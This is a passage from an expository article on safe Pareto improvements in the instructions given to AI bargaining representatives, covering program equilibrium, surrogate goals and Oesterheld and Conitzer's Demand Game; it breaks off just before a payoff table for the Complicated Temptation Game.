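# Safe Pareto improvements in the instructions given to AI bargaining representatives

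## Why delegated bargaining can fail, and what was known before 2016

A safe Pareto improvement changes the instructions that parties give their bargaining representatives so that every party ends up at least as well off, however the representatives would have bargained under the original instructions. The idea comes from the part of game theory that studies games people play through representatives, such as lawyers, diplomatic commissions or software. AI safety researchers work on it because they expect AI systems to bargain on behalf of people, and because bargaining between capable parties sometimes ends in a fight that both would have given something up to avoid.

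By 2016 game theorists had shown that parties who can make conditional commitments, of the form "I will if you will", can cooperate where players who can't make them would fail to. That work mostly concerned which agreements would hold once the parties had reached them. It left open what happens when each party commits to a different agreement.

### Games, dominance and equilibrium

Game theorists model a one-off strategic situation in which players choose simultaneously as a normal-form game. The game has a set of players, and each player has a set of actions and a utility function. An outcome consists of one action per player, and each utility function assigns a number to every outcome. Game theorists usually write the game as $(A,\mathbf{u})$, where $A=A_1\times\dots\times A_n$ is the set of outcomes for $n$ players and $\mathbf{u}$ maps each outcome to $n$ utilities, one per player.

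The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the traditional payoffs, which *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) also uses in its experiments on language models, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

An action $a_i$ of player $i$ strictly dominates another action $a_i'$ if

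$$u_i(a_i,a_{-i})>u_i(a_i',a_{-i})$$

for every combination $a_{-i}$ of actions by the other players. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it strictly dominates cooperating. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. (A strategy may be mixed, which means that the player picks among actions with fixed probabilities.) The only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

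One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if every player likes it at least as much. Most textbooks add that somebody must strictly gain. Oesterheld and Conitzer drop that condition in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, so an outcome counts as a Pareto improvement on itself, and they call an improvement "strict" when somebody gains. Their weaker definition suits the subject because a change of instructions that makes no difference in most cases and prevents a disaster in the rest still qualifies. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no strict improvement on it is available.

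### Two good players can still crash

Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it isn't clear what an unassisted player should do in Chicken. Two drivers head toward each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the driver who chooses the row.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

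Neither action dominates the other, since going straight is better against a driver who swerves and worse against one who doesn't. In each of the two equilibria without randomisation, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each driver goes straight with probability 1/3. They then crash one time in nine, and each driver's expected payoff is 14/3, or about 4.7, which is less than the 6 each would get if both swerved.

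Game theorists have no generally accepted way to decide which equilibrium a driver should aim for. They call this the equilibrium selection problem. Skill doesn't obviously help. A driver might reason that the other is sensible, that a sensible driver facing a determined opponent swerves, and that it's therefore safe to go straight. If both reason this way, they crash. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) call this miscoordination, meaning that each player's strategy belongs to some efficient equilibrium but the strategies together do not form one. They regard it as a particular danger in bargaining problems, where the players disagree about which efficient equilibrium is best, and give climate change, nuclear proliferation and military disputes as examples.

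### Handing the choice to a representative

In delegated bargaining, a representative bargains on behalf of a principal, the party with a stake in the outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide what to demand. A parliament could order its commission to take a particular action, but it trusts the commission's judgment more than its own. It would rather say something like "make whatever demands you think are best for our country", perhaps with a reward in proportion to how well things turn out. The default instruction is therefore to play the real game as well as possible.

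Their model makes four assumptions. First, the representatives have no interests that conflict with those of their principals, unlike in most of the economic literature on principals and agents, where the problem is that the agent has preferences of its own. Second, instructions bind the representatives as a contract would. Third, each side can see the other's instructions and make its own depend on them. Fourth, a representative told to play a game plays it in the ordinary way and cannot make further commitments or delegate again.

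Delegation alone does not help with equilibrium selection. Two highly skilled commissions can still hold out for different equilibria, and the parliaments then end up in the war they had hoped expert bargainers would prevent.

The principals could instruct their representatives to carry out a settlement instead of the gamble, but whether this is better for both depends on what each expects from the default. In the Chicken game, a candidate is the instruction "swerve if the other side's instruction is the same as this one", which gives each a sure 6 if both adopt it. If a principal expects the randomised equilibrium, the default is worth about 4.7 and the settlement is attractive. If it thinks that its representative will get the other driver to swerve nine times in ten and will crash the tenth time, the default is worth 6.3 and it should refuse. A principal that has no probabilities for the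 default's outcomes can't tell whether the settlement is an improvement.

Oesterheld and Conitzer think this last position is realistic. A principal delegates because it cannot or will not analyse the game, and since there is no agreed procedure for choosing among equilibria, it has no model to forecast with. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty without them. An orthodox Bayesian would reply that a decision-maker can always come up with some probabilities, however rough, and DiGiovanni and colleagues give their players probabilistic beliefs. Even with such probabilities, though, two principals who are each optimistic about their own representative may find no settlement that both expect to be better than the default.

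### Programs that read each other

Binding, mutually visible instructions can achieve a lot even without a clever representative. Theorists have studied the cleanest case, in which the instructions are computer programs. In a program game, also called an open-source game, each player submits a program that takes the other players' source code as input and returns an action in the original game. The players then receive the payoffs of the resulting outcome. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

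For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 all described essentially the same program: cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect. (Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the concept, though McAfee's paper is four years older.) If both players submit this program, the texts match, so both cooperate and earn 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and can earn at most 1. So neither player gains by deviating, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once.

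Tennenholtz (2004) named the idea and gave it a general theory in *Program Equilibrium*. He traced the trick to John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions for a machine to execute and a file. Other programs can read that file and compare it with themselves.

His main theorem needs one more definition. Player $i$'s minimax payoff, or threat point, is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold $i$ down if $i$ responds to them as well as possible:

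$$v_i=\min_{\sigma_{-i}}\ \max_{\sigma_i}\ u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}).$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is a mixed strategy for player $i$, and $\sigma_{-i}$ is a combination of mixed strategies for the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, the minimax payoff is 1, because the worst the opponent can do is defect. In Chicken it is 2, because the worst the opponent can do is go straight, and the best reply is to swerve.

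Call a combination of payoffs feasible if some combination of mixed strategies produces it. The theorem states that a feasible combination of payoffs arises in some program equilibrium if and only if it gives every player at least their minimax payoff. One half of this is easy, since a player who expects less than the minimax payoff can always do better by responding optimally to what the others do. For the other half, Tennenholtz wrote out a program that works for any number of players:

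1. It stores a target strategy for every player, which together produce the desired payoffs.
2. For every player who might deviate, it also stores the strategies with which the others can hold that player to the minimax payoff.
3. It compares its own text with each program that the other players have submitted.
4. If all the texts match, it plays its owner's part of the target. If one program differs, it plays its owner's part in punishing whoever submitted that program.

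A player who deviates alone therefore gets at most the minimax payoff, which is no better than the target payoff. Game theorists already had similar results, called folk theorems, for repeated games, where players punish a deviation in later rounds. Programs that read each other can punish it within a single round.

The construction is idealised in several ways. Every program must halt, which Tennenholtz ensured by allowing only programs without loops. The players must be able to inspect each other's code and trust that it is what will run. The programs are compared word for word, so one extra space in either triggers the punishment. Later schemes replaced the comparison with more robust methods, such as searching for a proof that the other program will cooperate, or simulating that program.

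### Many possible agreements and no way to choose

The theorem helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma because mutual cooperation is an obvious target. It helps less in Chicken, where the payoff pairs (7, 2), (2, 7) and (6, 6) all satisfy its condition. So does the randomised equilibrium, in which the players sometimes crash and get about 4.7 each on average. All of these are program equilibria, and the theorem doesn't favour any of them. The players still have to choose an equilibrium, but from infinitely many in the program game instead of a few in the original game.

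Tennenholtz's own program can fail badly in this way. Suppose that both drivers submit it, but each sets the target to the outcome in which the other driver swerves. Because the two texts differ, each program treats the other's owner as a deviator and plays the punishing strategy, which in Chicken is to go straight. The punishment meant to enforce agreement therefore makes them crash, even though each driver's program is part of an excellent equilibrium.

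More flexible programs don't automatically fix this. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two people let AI assistants arrange a meeting. Each assistant chooses one of three time slots, and the meeting takes place only if they choose the same one. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If they don't meet, each gets 0.

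Suppose the first person thinks it likely that the second will submit a fairly accommodating program, which chooses slot 2 unless the other program is "always slot 1", in which case it chooses slot 1. The best reply is "always slot 1", which gets the first person 3. If the only other possibility is that the second person submits "always slot 2", then "always slot 1" is still the best choice whenever the accommodating program has a probability of more than one third, because no alternative can get more than 1 against either program. The second person may reason in the same way about the first. Then one submits "always slot 1", the other submits "always slot 2", and no meeting takes place.

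Each person chose reasonably given what they believed about the other, but both had guessed wrong. A Nash equilibrium rules out such wrong guesses by definition. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that the earlier literature on program games studied equilibria but not the failure to reach one.

In the scheduling problem, the two people could toss a shared coin, with heads for slot 1 and tails for slot 2, which would give each an expected 2. Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't cover this, because his players randomise independently, and in this game no independent randomisation gives both of them 2. Fortnow (2008) recounts that Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a folk theorem for correlated play, which includes joint coin tosses, in a more general model of commitment. But the coin toss is then just one more possible outcome, and a person who believes that the other is about to give way has no reason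 to accept it.

### Changing preferences as a way to commit

In another line of work before 2016, players deliberately change what their representatives want, which on the surface looks much closer to safe Pareto improvements. Amartya Sen proposed the idea in 1974, and Werner Raub developed it into a general model in 1990. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss both at some length, mostly to explain why their own aim differs from that of the earlier work.

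In Raub's model, each player gives a representative a new utility function, every representative can see all the new functions, and the representatives then play the game with those preferences. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can give the representative what Sen called Assurance Game preferences. Such a representative prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects, and it prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. With the payoffs given earlier, the player only needs to lower the representative's value for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 2.

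If both players do this, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium between the representatives. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but it is worse for both players, so they can reasonably hope that the representatives will avoid it. If only one player does it, the other's representative still has the old preferences and defects regardless. The representative with the new preferences anticipates this and defects too. Changing preferences therefore doesn't expose a player to exploitation, and the other player gains nothing by declining to follow. In effect, the new utility function is a promise to cooperate if the other side makes the same promise, which is why Oesterheld and Conitzer describe Raub's paper as arguably very early work on program equilibrium, with utility functions as the programming language.

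Sen and Raub change preferences to create a commitment, while Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that players can already commit and change preferences for another reason. The more important difference is that Raub assumes everyone can predict the default outcome, as they can in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it is mutual defection. Improving on a known bad outcome is comparatively easy. In a game like Chicken, nobody knows what outcome the default instructions would have led to, so a change has to be an improvement whatever that outcome is.

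### Why AI raises the stakes

Human negotiators can rarely play anything like a program game, because they can't show each other their intentions and can usually go back on what they have said. AI systems might be able to do much better. For example, an AI might deploy subagents bound to instructions that others can audit, as DiGiovanni suggests in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan of work for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between powerful AIs. Auditable instructions would make McAfee's kind of conditional cooperation possible in high-stakes negotiations.

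It would also make committing to the wrong thing easier. An old tactic in Chicken is to rip out the steering wheel in full view of the other driver, who then has to swerve. The tactic works as long as only one driver uses it and the other sees it in time. DiGiovanni describes an AI version in which two AIs dispute a resource, and each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of it. Each AI can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, so both may lock in 60% before either sees what the other has done. The two successors then demand 120% between them, and neither can back down.

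DiGiovanni doubts that making the commitment conditional is enough to solve the problem. Under such a commitment, an AI would demand 60% unless it found that the other side had made an incompatible commitment. The AI might reason that if its counterpart can see this escape clause, the counterpart will exploit it by making a high demand and waiting for the clause to take effect. Both sides would then have a reason to leave the clause out.

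## The first formal proposal, 2016 to 2022

When each side in a negotiation commits to the outcome it likes best, the commitments may be incompatible. A safe Pareto improvement doesn't require the parties to agree on an outcome. In the simplest cases, they change only what happens if the negotiation fails, and let the negotiation run as it would have anyway. The idea came out of work on the narrower problem of making threats less harmful to their targets.

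### From threats to bargaining

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the first version of the idea in 2016 while working there, but did not publish it. The term "surrogate goal" comes from a 2017 blog post, Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. The post imagines an agent, Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. To prepare for this, Alice changes her goals so that she cares more than anything about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If Bob knows this, he will threaten to make the sphere instead.

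Alice may still pay, because she now finds the sphere horrifying, so the change doesn't stop extortion. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he only creates a platinum sphere, and Alice survives.

Baumann spends most of the post on the difficulties of making this work. The sphere has to be something that almost never turns up by accident, so that Alice can otherwise carry on as before. It also has to be separate from what she originally cared about. If she chose "prevent murder" as her surrogate goal, a death threat would target both goals. And Bob has to believe that she has really adopted the new goal. If he thinks it is a ruse, he will threaten her life as before.

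The new threat may also be more or less attractive to Bob than the old one. Death threats are illegal and threats to make platinum spheres presumably aren't, so the change might encourage extortion. But if spheres are very hard to make, Bob loses an opportunity for extortion, and he might punish Alice for considering the change. The punishment would target her original goal, because she has no other yet. Baumann therefore wants the change to leave threats exactly as attractive as before, and Alice to respond to them exactly as she would have before. No fixed surrogate goal is likely to do this in every situation, because the difficulty of making a sphere depends on mining technology and on who is making it.

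Baumann thought the trick would be more realistic for advanced AI systems than for people, who can't easily rewrite their own goals. An AI that controls valuable resources and has learned what humans want might face another AI that threatens to kill people. The first AI's developers could build in a surrogate goal from the start, and the other AI might be able to verify that goal by simulating the first.

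The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar device and rejected it. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky 2017) describes an AI with the utility function $U=V+W$, where $V$ represents human values. The extra term $W$ makes the AI regard a piece of paper bearing a certain string of characters as the worst thing that could happen. An extortionist would then threaten to produce the paper. Yudkowsky objected that the AI would realise that anyone who made the paper did so only because of $W$, so it would leave $W$ out of any successor it built. Baumann replied that an agent could commit to keeping its new goals, for example by valuing them for their own sake, but was unsure whether this was satisfactory.

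Oesterheld and Conitzer formalized the idea in a 2021 conference paper and published a longer version in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* in October 2022. They considered games in general rather than only a threatener and a victim. In their main example, both parties change what their representatives care about, each on condition that the other does too. They made Baumann's requirement that threats stay equally attractive more precise by requiring that the representatives face a bargaining problem with the same structure as the old one.

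### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example is the dispute over the oil-rich desert. The two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, each decide whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert, so each has four actions:

- DL: raise no military and send only the country's leader to demand the desert.
- RL: raise no military and demand nothing.
- DM: demand the desert with the military.
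- RM: refrain from demanding it, but keep a military to defend the country's existing borders.

Aliceland chooses the row, and its payoff comes first.

| | DL | RL | DM | RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DL** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | −5, 5 | −5, 5 |
| **RL** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | −5, 5 | −5, 5 |
| **DM** | 5, −5 | 5, −5 | −5, −5 | 2, 0 |
| **RM** | 5, −5 | 5, −5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries arm and both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war and each gets −5. If both arm and only one demands the desert, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both arm and neither demands it, each gets 1. If neither country arms, the payoffs are the same, except that if both send their leaders to demand the desert, no war follows and each gets 1. If only one country arms, it invades the other and gets 5, while the other gets −5.

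Both countries would be safer if neither armed, but neither can safely go without an army if the other has one. Against the other side's four actions, in the order of the table, RM earns 5, 5, 0 and 1. DL earns 1, 2, −5 and −5, and RL earns 0, 1, −5 and −5. RM earns more in every case, so it strictly dominates both unarmed actions. Once those are removed, the remaining game is much like Chicken, with war in place of the crash.

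Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that the parliaments tell their commissions to choose only between DL and RL. They also tell them to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as though it were as bad as war. The commissions then play this game:

| | DL | RL |
|---|---|---|
| **DL** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 |
| **RL** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments could make the commissions care about these numbers by basing their pay on them. If both commissions demand the desert, each receives the pay for −5. The countries get 1 each, because neither has an army and there is no war.

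The invented −5 serves the same purpose as the platinum sphere, and the proposal wouldn't be safe without it. If the parliaments simply banned armies and let the commissions value the unarmed outcomes correctly, making a demand would earn 1 instead of 0 against another demand, and 2 instead of 1 against restraint. Both commissions would make demands, and each country would get 1 for certain. That is far better than war, but it is worse for Aliceland if its commission would otherwise have won the desert and a payoff of 2. A parliament that was very confident in its negotiators would refuse. With the −5, the commissions face the same gamble as before, and Aliceland keeps whatever advantage its negotiators had.

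Each parliament must also make its instruction conditional on the other's. If Aliceland told its commission to play the new game no matter what, Bobbesia could order its own commission to play DM, or leave it with the default instruction, under which it would arm. Either way, Bobbesia would get 5 and Aliceland would get −5. So each parliament tells its commission, roughly, "play the new game if the other side's instruction is the same as this one, and otherwise play DM".

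### What makes an improvement safe

Let $\Gamma$ be the original game and let $\mathbf{u}$ be the principals' true payoffs. A subset game $\Gamma^s$ uses some or all of the actions in $\Gamma$ and may attach different payoffs to them, as the second table does. Oesterheld and Conitzer write $\Pi(\Gamma)$ for the outcome that the representatives reach when their principals tell them to play $\Gamma$. The principals don't know this outcome in advance, so $\Pi(\Gamma)$ is a random variable, but they don't need to know its distribution.

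$\Gamma^s$ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on $\Gamma$ if

$$\mathbf{u}(\Pi(\Gamma^s))\ \geq\ \mathbf{u}(\Pi(\Gamma))\quad\text{with certainty,}$$

where the inequality holds for every player. It is a strict SPI if, in addition, some player has a positive probability of gaining.

Both sides of the inequality use the true payoffs $\mathbf{u}$, so a parliament can't create an improvement just by writing higher numbers into its commission's contract. The inequality also compares the outcomes that would actually occur in the two games, so an improvement on average isn't enough.

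Oesterheld and Conitzer justify this strict standard by imagining a principal who has several models of how the representatives think but no probabilities for the models. The principal can still prefer the new instruction if it does at least as well under every model and better under at least one. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard this as the only widely accepted basis for choosing without probabilities.

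Principals who do have forecasts may still be unable to use them to find a settlement, because they may not report them honestly. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that a player in Chicken has a reason to claim that it expects the other to swerve, whatever it really believes. The claim implies that the player intends to go straight, which pressures the other to swerve.

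### Outcome correspondence

The definition compares play in two games, but the representatives will play only one of them. To show that something is an SPI, one needs a claim about how their behaviour in the two games is related. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this an outcome correspondence.

Let $\Phi$ be a rule that assigns to each outcome of $\Gamma$ a set of outcomes of another game $\Gamma'$. They write

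$$\Gamma\sim_\Phi\Gamma'\quad\text{if}\quad\Pi(\Gamma')\in\Phi(\Pi(\Gamma))\text{ with certainty.}$$

The claim $\Gamma\sim_\Phi\Gamma'$ means that if $\Gamma$ would end in outcome $\mathbf{a}$, then $\Gamma'$ would end in one of the outcomes in $\Phi(\mathbf{a})$. If $\Phi(\mathbf{a})$ contains a single outcome, the claim is as precise as it can be. If $\Phi(\mathbf{a})$ contains every outcome of $\Gamma'$ for every $\mathbf{a}$, the claim is always true and carries no information. If $\Phi(\mathbf{a})$ is empty, the representatives never reach $\mathbf{a}$ in $\Gamma$. One can reverse correspondences and also chain them: if $\Gamma\sim_\Phi\Gamma'$ and $\Gamma'\sim_\Psi\Gamma''$, then $\Gamma\sim_{\Psi\circ\Phi}\Gamma''$.

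A correspondence $\Phi$ is Pareto-improving if, for every outcome $\mathbf{a}$ of the first game, all outcomes in $\Phi(\mathbf{a})$ are at least as good as $\mathbf{a}$ for every player. The main theorem states that $\Gamma^s$ is an SPI on $\Gamma$ if and only if there is a Pareto-improving outcome correspondence from $\Gamma$ to $\Gamma^s$.

Suppose that there is such a correspondence. Then $\Pi(\Gamma^s)$ always lies in the set that the correspondence assigns to $\Pi(\Gamma)$, and every outcome in that set is at least as good as $\Pi(\Gamma)$ for every player. So $\Gamma^s$ is an SPI. Conversely, suppose that $\Gamma^s$ is an SPI, and let $\Phi(\mathbf{a})$ be the set of all outcomes of $\Gamma^s$ that are at least as good as $\mathbf{a}$ for every player. By the definition of an SPI, $\Pi(\Gamma^s)$ always lies in $\Phi(\Pi(\Gamma))$, so $\Phi$ is a Pareto-improving correspondence.

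The second half is close to a restatement of the definition, and the theorem alone doesn't produce any SPIs. It does show that a principal needs grounds for believing that the representatives' behaviour in the two games corresponds in a way that leaves nobody worse off. Except in trivial cases, those grounds have to come from assumptions about the representatives.

### Two assumptions about the representatives

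Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions. The first is that representatives never play a strictly dominated action, and that deleting such an action from the game doesn't change how they play the rest. Because correspondences chain together, one can keep deleting strictly dominated actions until no player has any left. The game is then fully reduced.

The second assumption is that representatives play isomorphic games in matching ways. Two games are isomorphic if they are the same up to renaming the actions and changing the scale on which each player's payoffs are measured. Formally, there must be a one-to-one matching $\Phi_i$ between each player's actions in the two games, and numbers $\lambda_i>0$ and $c_i$ for each player, such that

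$$u_i(a_1,\dots,a_n)=\lambda_i\,u_i'(\Phi_1(a_1),\dots,\Phi_n(a_n))+c_i$$

for every outcome. Rescaling and shifting shouldn't affect play, since utilities have no natural unit or zero point, just as a temperature is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The 2021 paper left this out for simplicity and required the payoffs to be equal, which is enough for the Demand Game.

Some pairs of games are isomorphic in more than one way, so the assumption is only that play follows one of the isomorphisms. Rock–Paper–Scissors, for example, is isomorphic to itself if one renames Rock as Paper, Paper as Scissors and Scissors as Rock. If play had to follow every isomorphism, a representative who plays Rock would have to play Paper in the same game. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), a later paper on SPIs, builds this into the correspondence by matching each outcome with the set of all outcomes that some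 isomorphism assigns to it. A principal rarely needs to know which isomorphism applies, because Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if one isomorphism between two games is Pareto-improving, all of them are.

With these two assumptions, the result for the Demand Game takes four steps:

1. RM strictly dominates DL and RL for both countries. By the first assumption, the commissions play the full game exactly as they would play the smaller game with only DM and RM.
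2. The smaller game has the same payoffs as the game in the second table if one matches DM with DL and RM with RL. By the second assumption, the commissions play the two in matching ways. No other isomorphism between them exists.
3. Chaining the two correspondences together gives one from the original Demand Game to the new game.
4. Comparing the true payoffs of matching outcomes shows that this correspondence is Pareto-improving, so by the theorem the new game is an SPI.

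| Outcome by default | Matching outcome in the new game | True payoffs by default | True payoffs in the new game |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM, DM | DL, DL | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| DM, RM | DL, RL | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| RM, DM | RL, DL | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| RM, RM | RL, RL | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Only the first row changes. If war had any chance of happening under the default instructions, the SPI is strict.

Each country gains 6 if the default would have led to war, and nothing otherwise, so its average gain is six times the probability of war. If the four armed outcomes are equally likely, that probability is 1/4, and each country's average payoff rises from −0.5 to 1. In the equilibrium in which the commissions randomise, each plays DM with probability 1/6. War then happens one time in 36, and the average payoff rises from 5/6 to 1. A parliament that trusts neither forecast, or has no forecast, can still accept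 the new instruction, because its country loses nothing in any row of the table.

(Oesterheld and Conitzer set the payoff of war at −3 in a draft from December 2021. This raises the probability of DM in the randomised equilibrium to 1/4, a figure that also appears in the journal version. It also means that DM strictly dominates the unarmed actions. With −5, it only ties with them when the other side plays DM. The argument works with either number, since RM strictly dominates them in both cases.)

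Sauerberg and Oesterheld call an SPI "simple" when every outcome that could happen under the new instructions is at least as good for everyone as every outcome that could happen by default. A simple SPI doesn't need the second assumption. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the first assumption already makes mutual defection the certain default, so an instruction to cooperate if the other side does too is better for both. The Demand Game has no simple SPI, because every possible new outcome would have to give each country at least the 2 it gets when it alone makes an armed demand, and no outcome gives both countries that much. The new instructions therefore have to use the isomorphism to preserve who wins and who loses.

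In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld use this recipe as the definition of an SPI. They first reduce both games by removing strictly dominated actions. The new game is an SPI if the reduced games are isomorphic and the isomorphism makes no player worse off in any outcome and some player better off in at least one. This definition takes the two assumptions for granted, whereas the original does not specify how a principal might come to know that an instruction is safe.

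### How plausible the assumptions are

Game theorists have rarely questioned the removal of strictly dominated actions. No Nash equilibrium includes an action removed this way. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that the assumption is plausible only if the representatives play once and can't make further commitments or delegate again. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a player may benefit from cooperating even though defecting strictly dominates cooperating within each round.

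They couldn't also have removed weakly dominated actions, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Unlike with strictly dominated actions, the order of removal determines which single outcome remains in some games. If no removal changed how the representatives played, they would have to end up in two different outcomes at once in those games.

The two assumptions also fail to yield some SPIs that look obvious. Suppose Aliceland has another action, DM′, which gives both countries the same payoffs as DM against an armed opponent and slightly different ones against an unarmed opponent. The strategic situation has hardly changed, but the assumptions now yield only trivial SPIs. Oesterheld and Conitzer would need a further assumption that lets them delete one of two actions with identical payoffs.

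To show that the two assumptions don't contradict each other, they describe representatives who satisfy both. Each representative owns a book with one fully reduced game on each page, and every fully reduced game is isomorphic to exactly one game in the book. To play a game, a representative deletes the strictly dominated actions, finds the page with the isomorphic game, and takes the action recommended there. The representative reaches the same page if someone first removes a strictly dominated action from the original game or renames its actions.

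The books recommend definite actions. That would be foolish in a game like Rock–Paper–Scissors, so the authors suppose that the printer chose the recommendations at random. A commission that rolls dice anew in each game fits the definition less well. It may make demands equally often in both versions of the Demand Game, so that each country gains as much on average. But Aliceland might not win the desert in the new game even when it would have won it in the old one.

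The books show that such representatives are possible, but not that real commissions or AI systems behave like this. The most obvious reason to doubt that they do comes from Thomas Schelling's work on focal points. Schelling observed that people often coordinate using features of a situation that are missing from a payoff table. If two people win a prize for naming the same side of a coin, most will say heads, although heads and tails have identical payoffs. If names and context influence what players do, two games with the same payoffs might be played differently.

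The two versions of the Demand Game differ in this way. A commission that would hesitate to send an army might send its leader without much thought, even if its contract sets the same penalty for a clash. Suppose that by default Aliceland would have made an armed demand and Bobbesia would have refrained, for payoffs of 2 and 0. If Bobbesia's commission is bolder without armies, both make demands in the new game and each country gets 1. The new instruction then leaves Aliceland worse off, so it wasn't safe. The countries' true payoffs in the new game always add up to 2, so whenever the default would have been peaceful, a failure of the assumption can only shift payoff from one country to the other.

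Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that relevant context should count as information that comes with the game, separate from its actions and payoffs. The assumption then either doesn't apply to games with relevant context, or applies only if one translates the context together with the actions. They don't work out how to translate context, and assume for the rest of the paper that no context matters. This reply defends the assumption by narrowing it. One would still have to observe or inspect a particular representative to learn whether it treats a harmless clash exactly as it would treat a war.

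Focal points could also weaken the case for SPIs by making the default predictable. Both countries in the Demand Game are in the same position, so one might expect their commissions to play the equilibrium that treats them alike, in which each randomises. The parliaments could then calculate the default's expected payoffs and agree on something better. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that some games have one focal equilibrium that everybody expects, but maintain that many do not.

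### Playing the new game in equilibrium

An SPI is better for both countries if both adopt it, but each might do better by submitting a different instruction. Oesterheld and Conitzer rule this out with a program equilibrium. Unlike earlier programs, theirs can contain the command "play $\Pi_i(\Gamma')$", which hands the game $\Gamma'$ over to player $i$'s representative. The principal who writes the program needn't know how the representative will decide.

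The obvious condition for such a program is "if the other program plays the new game against me, play the new game". To check this, each program might run the other, which would run the first, and so on without end. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this problem by adapting Tennenholtz's program, which compares the programs' texts. If all the texts match, each program tells its owner's representative to play the new game $\Gamma^s$, whereas Tennenholtz's program plays a fixed strategy. If player $j$ has submitted a different program, the others hold $j$ down to the minimax payoff $v_j$, as in Tennenholtz's version.

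Suppose that the default instructions give each player at least the minimax payoff on average. A player $i$ who deviates alone then gets at most $v_i$, and

$$v_i\ \leq\ \mathbb{E}[u_i(\Pi(\Gamma))]\ \leq\ \mathbb{E}[u_i(\Pi(\Gamma^s))].$$

The first inequality holds by assumption, and the second holds because $\Gamma^s$ is an SPI. No player gains by deviating, so under this condition some program equilibrium implements the SPI.

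In the Demand Game, the worst one country can do to the other is play DM. The best reply is RM, which gives a minimax payoff of 0. Every outcome of the new game has a true payoff of at least 0 for both countries, so neither can gain by deviating, however the commissions play. This holds even if the four armed outcomes are equally likely by default. The default is then worth −0.5, less than the minimax payoff, so the theorem's condition fails, but that condition is sufficient, not necessary.

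The authors suggest two ways to put this into practice. Principals could hire people under contracts that refer to each other, so that each representative's pay follows the second table if the other side has signed a matching contract. In a more futuristic version, the representatives would be software agents whose goals are set out in smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that anyone can check.

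The theorem doesn't guarantee that the countries will arrive at this equilibrium. As with Tennenholtz's program, a small difference in wording would lead both sides to carry out the punishment, which here is war. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an alternative that would avoid this accident, a single contract that takes effect only once both parliaments have signed it.

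## One-sided instructions, finding an improvement and choosing between several

In the Demand Game, the improvement works only if both countries change their instructions. In other games, one party can change its instructions while the others keep theirs, and everyone still ends up at least as well off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a unilateral SPI, in which every player but one keeps their original actions and payoffs.

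### When one side acts alone

In their simplest example, Player 1 can steal from a resource that she shares with Player 2, or refrain. Stealing strictly dominates refraining, so Player 2 expects theft and guards the resource. Player 1 then gets 1 and Player 2 gets 2. If Player 1 first commits to refrain, Player 2 does best to leave the resource unguarded, and each gets 4. This is an ordinary commitment. Player 1 can predict the outcome with and without it, so she only has to compare the two.

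The Complicated Temptation Game adds a choice whose outcome nobody can predict. Each player deploys a robot, and each robot works on Project 1 or Project 2. Player 1 values Project 1 more and Player 2 values Project 2 more, but the robots are more effective if they work on the same one. Robot 1 can also give in to temptation and steal as much of the shared resource as possible (T), or refrain (R). Robot 2 manages the resource and can control access tightly (C), which slows both robots down, or allow free access (F). Oesterheld and Conitzer use the payoffs below. The number in each action's name is the project, Robot 1 chooses the column, and Player 1's payoff comes first:

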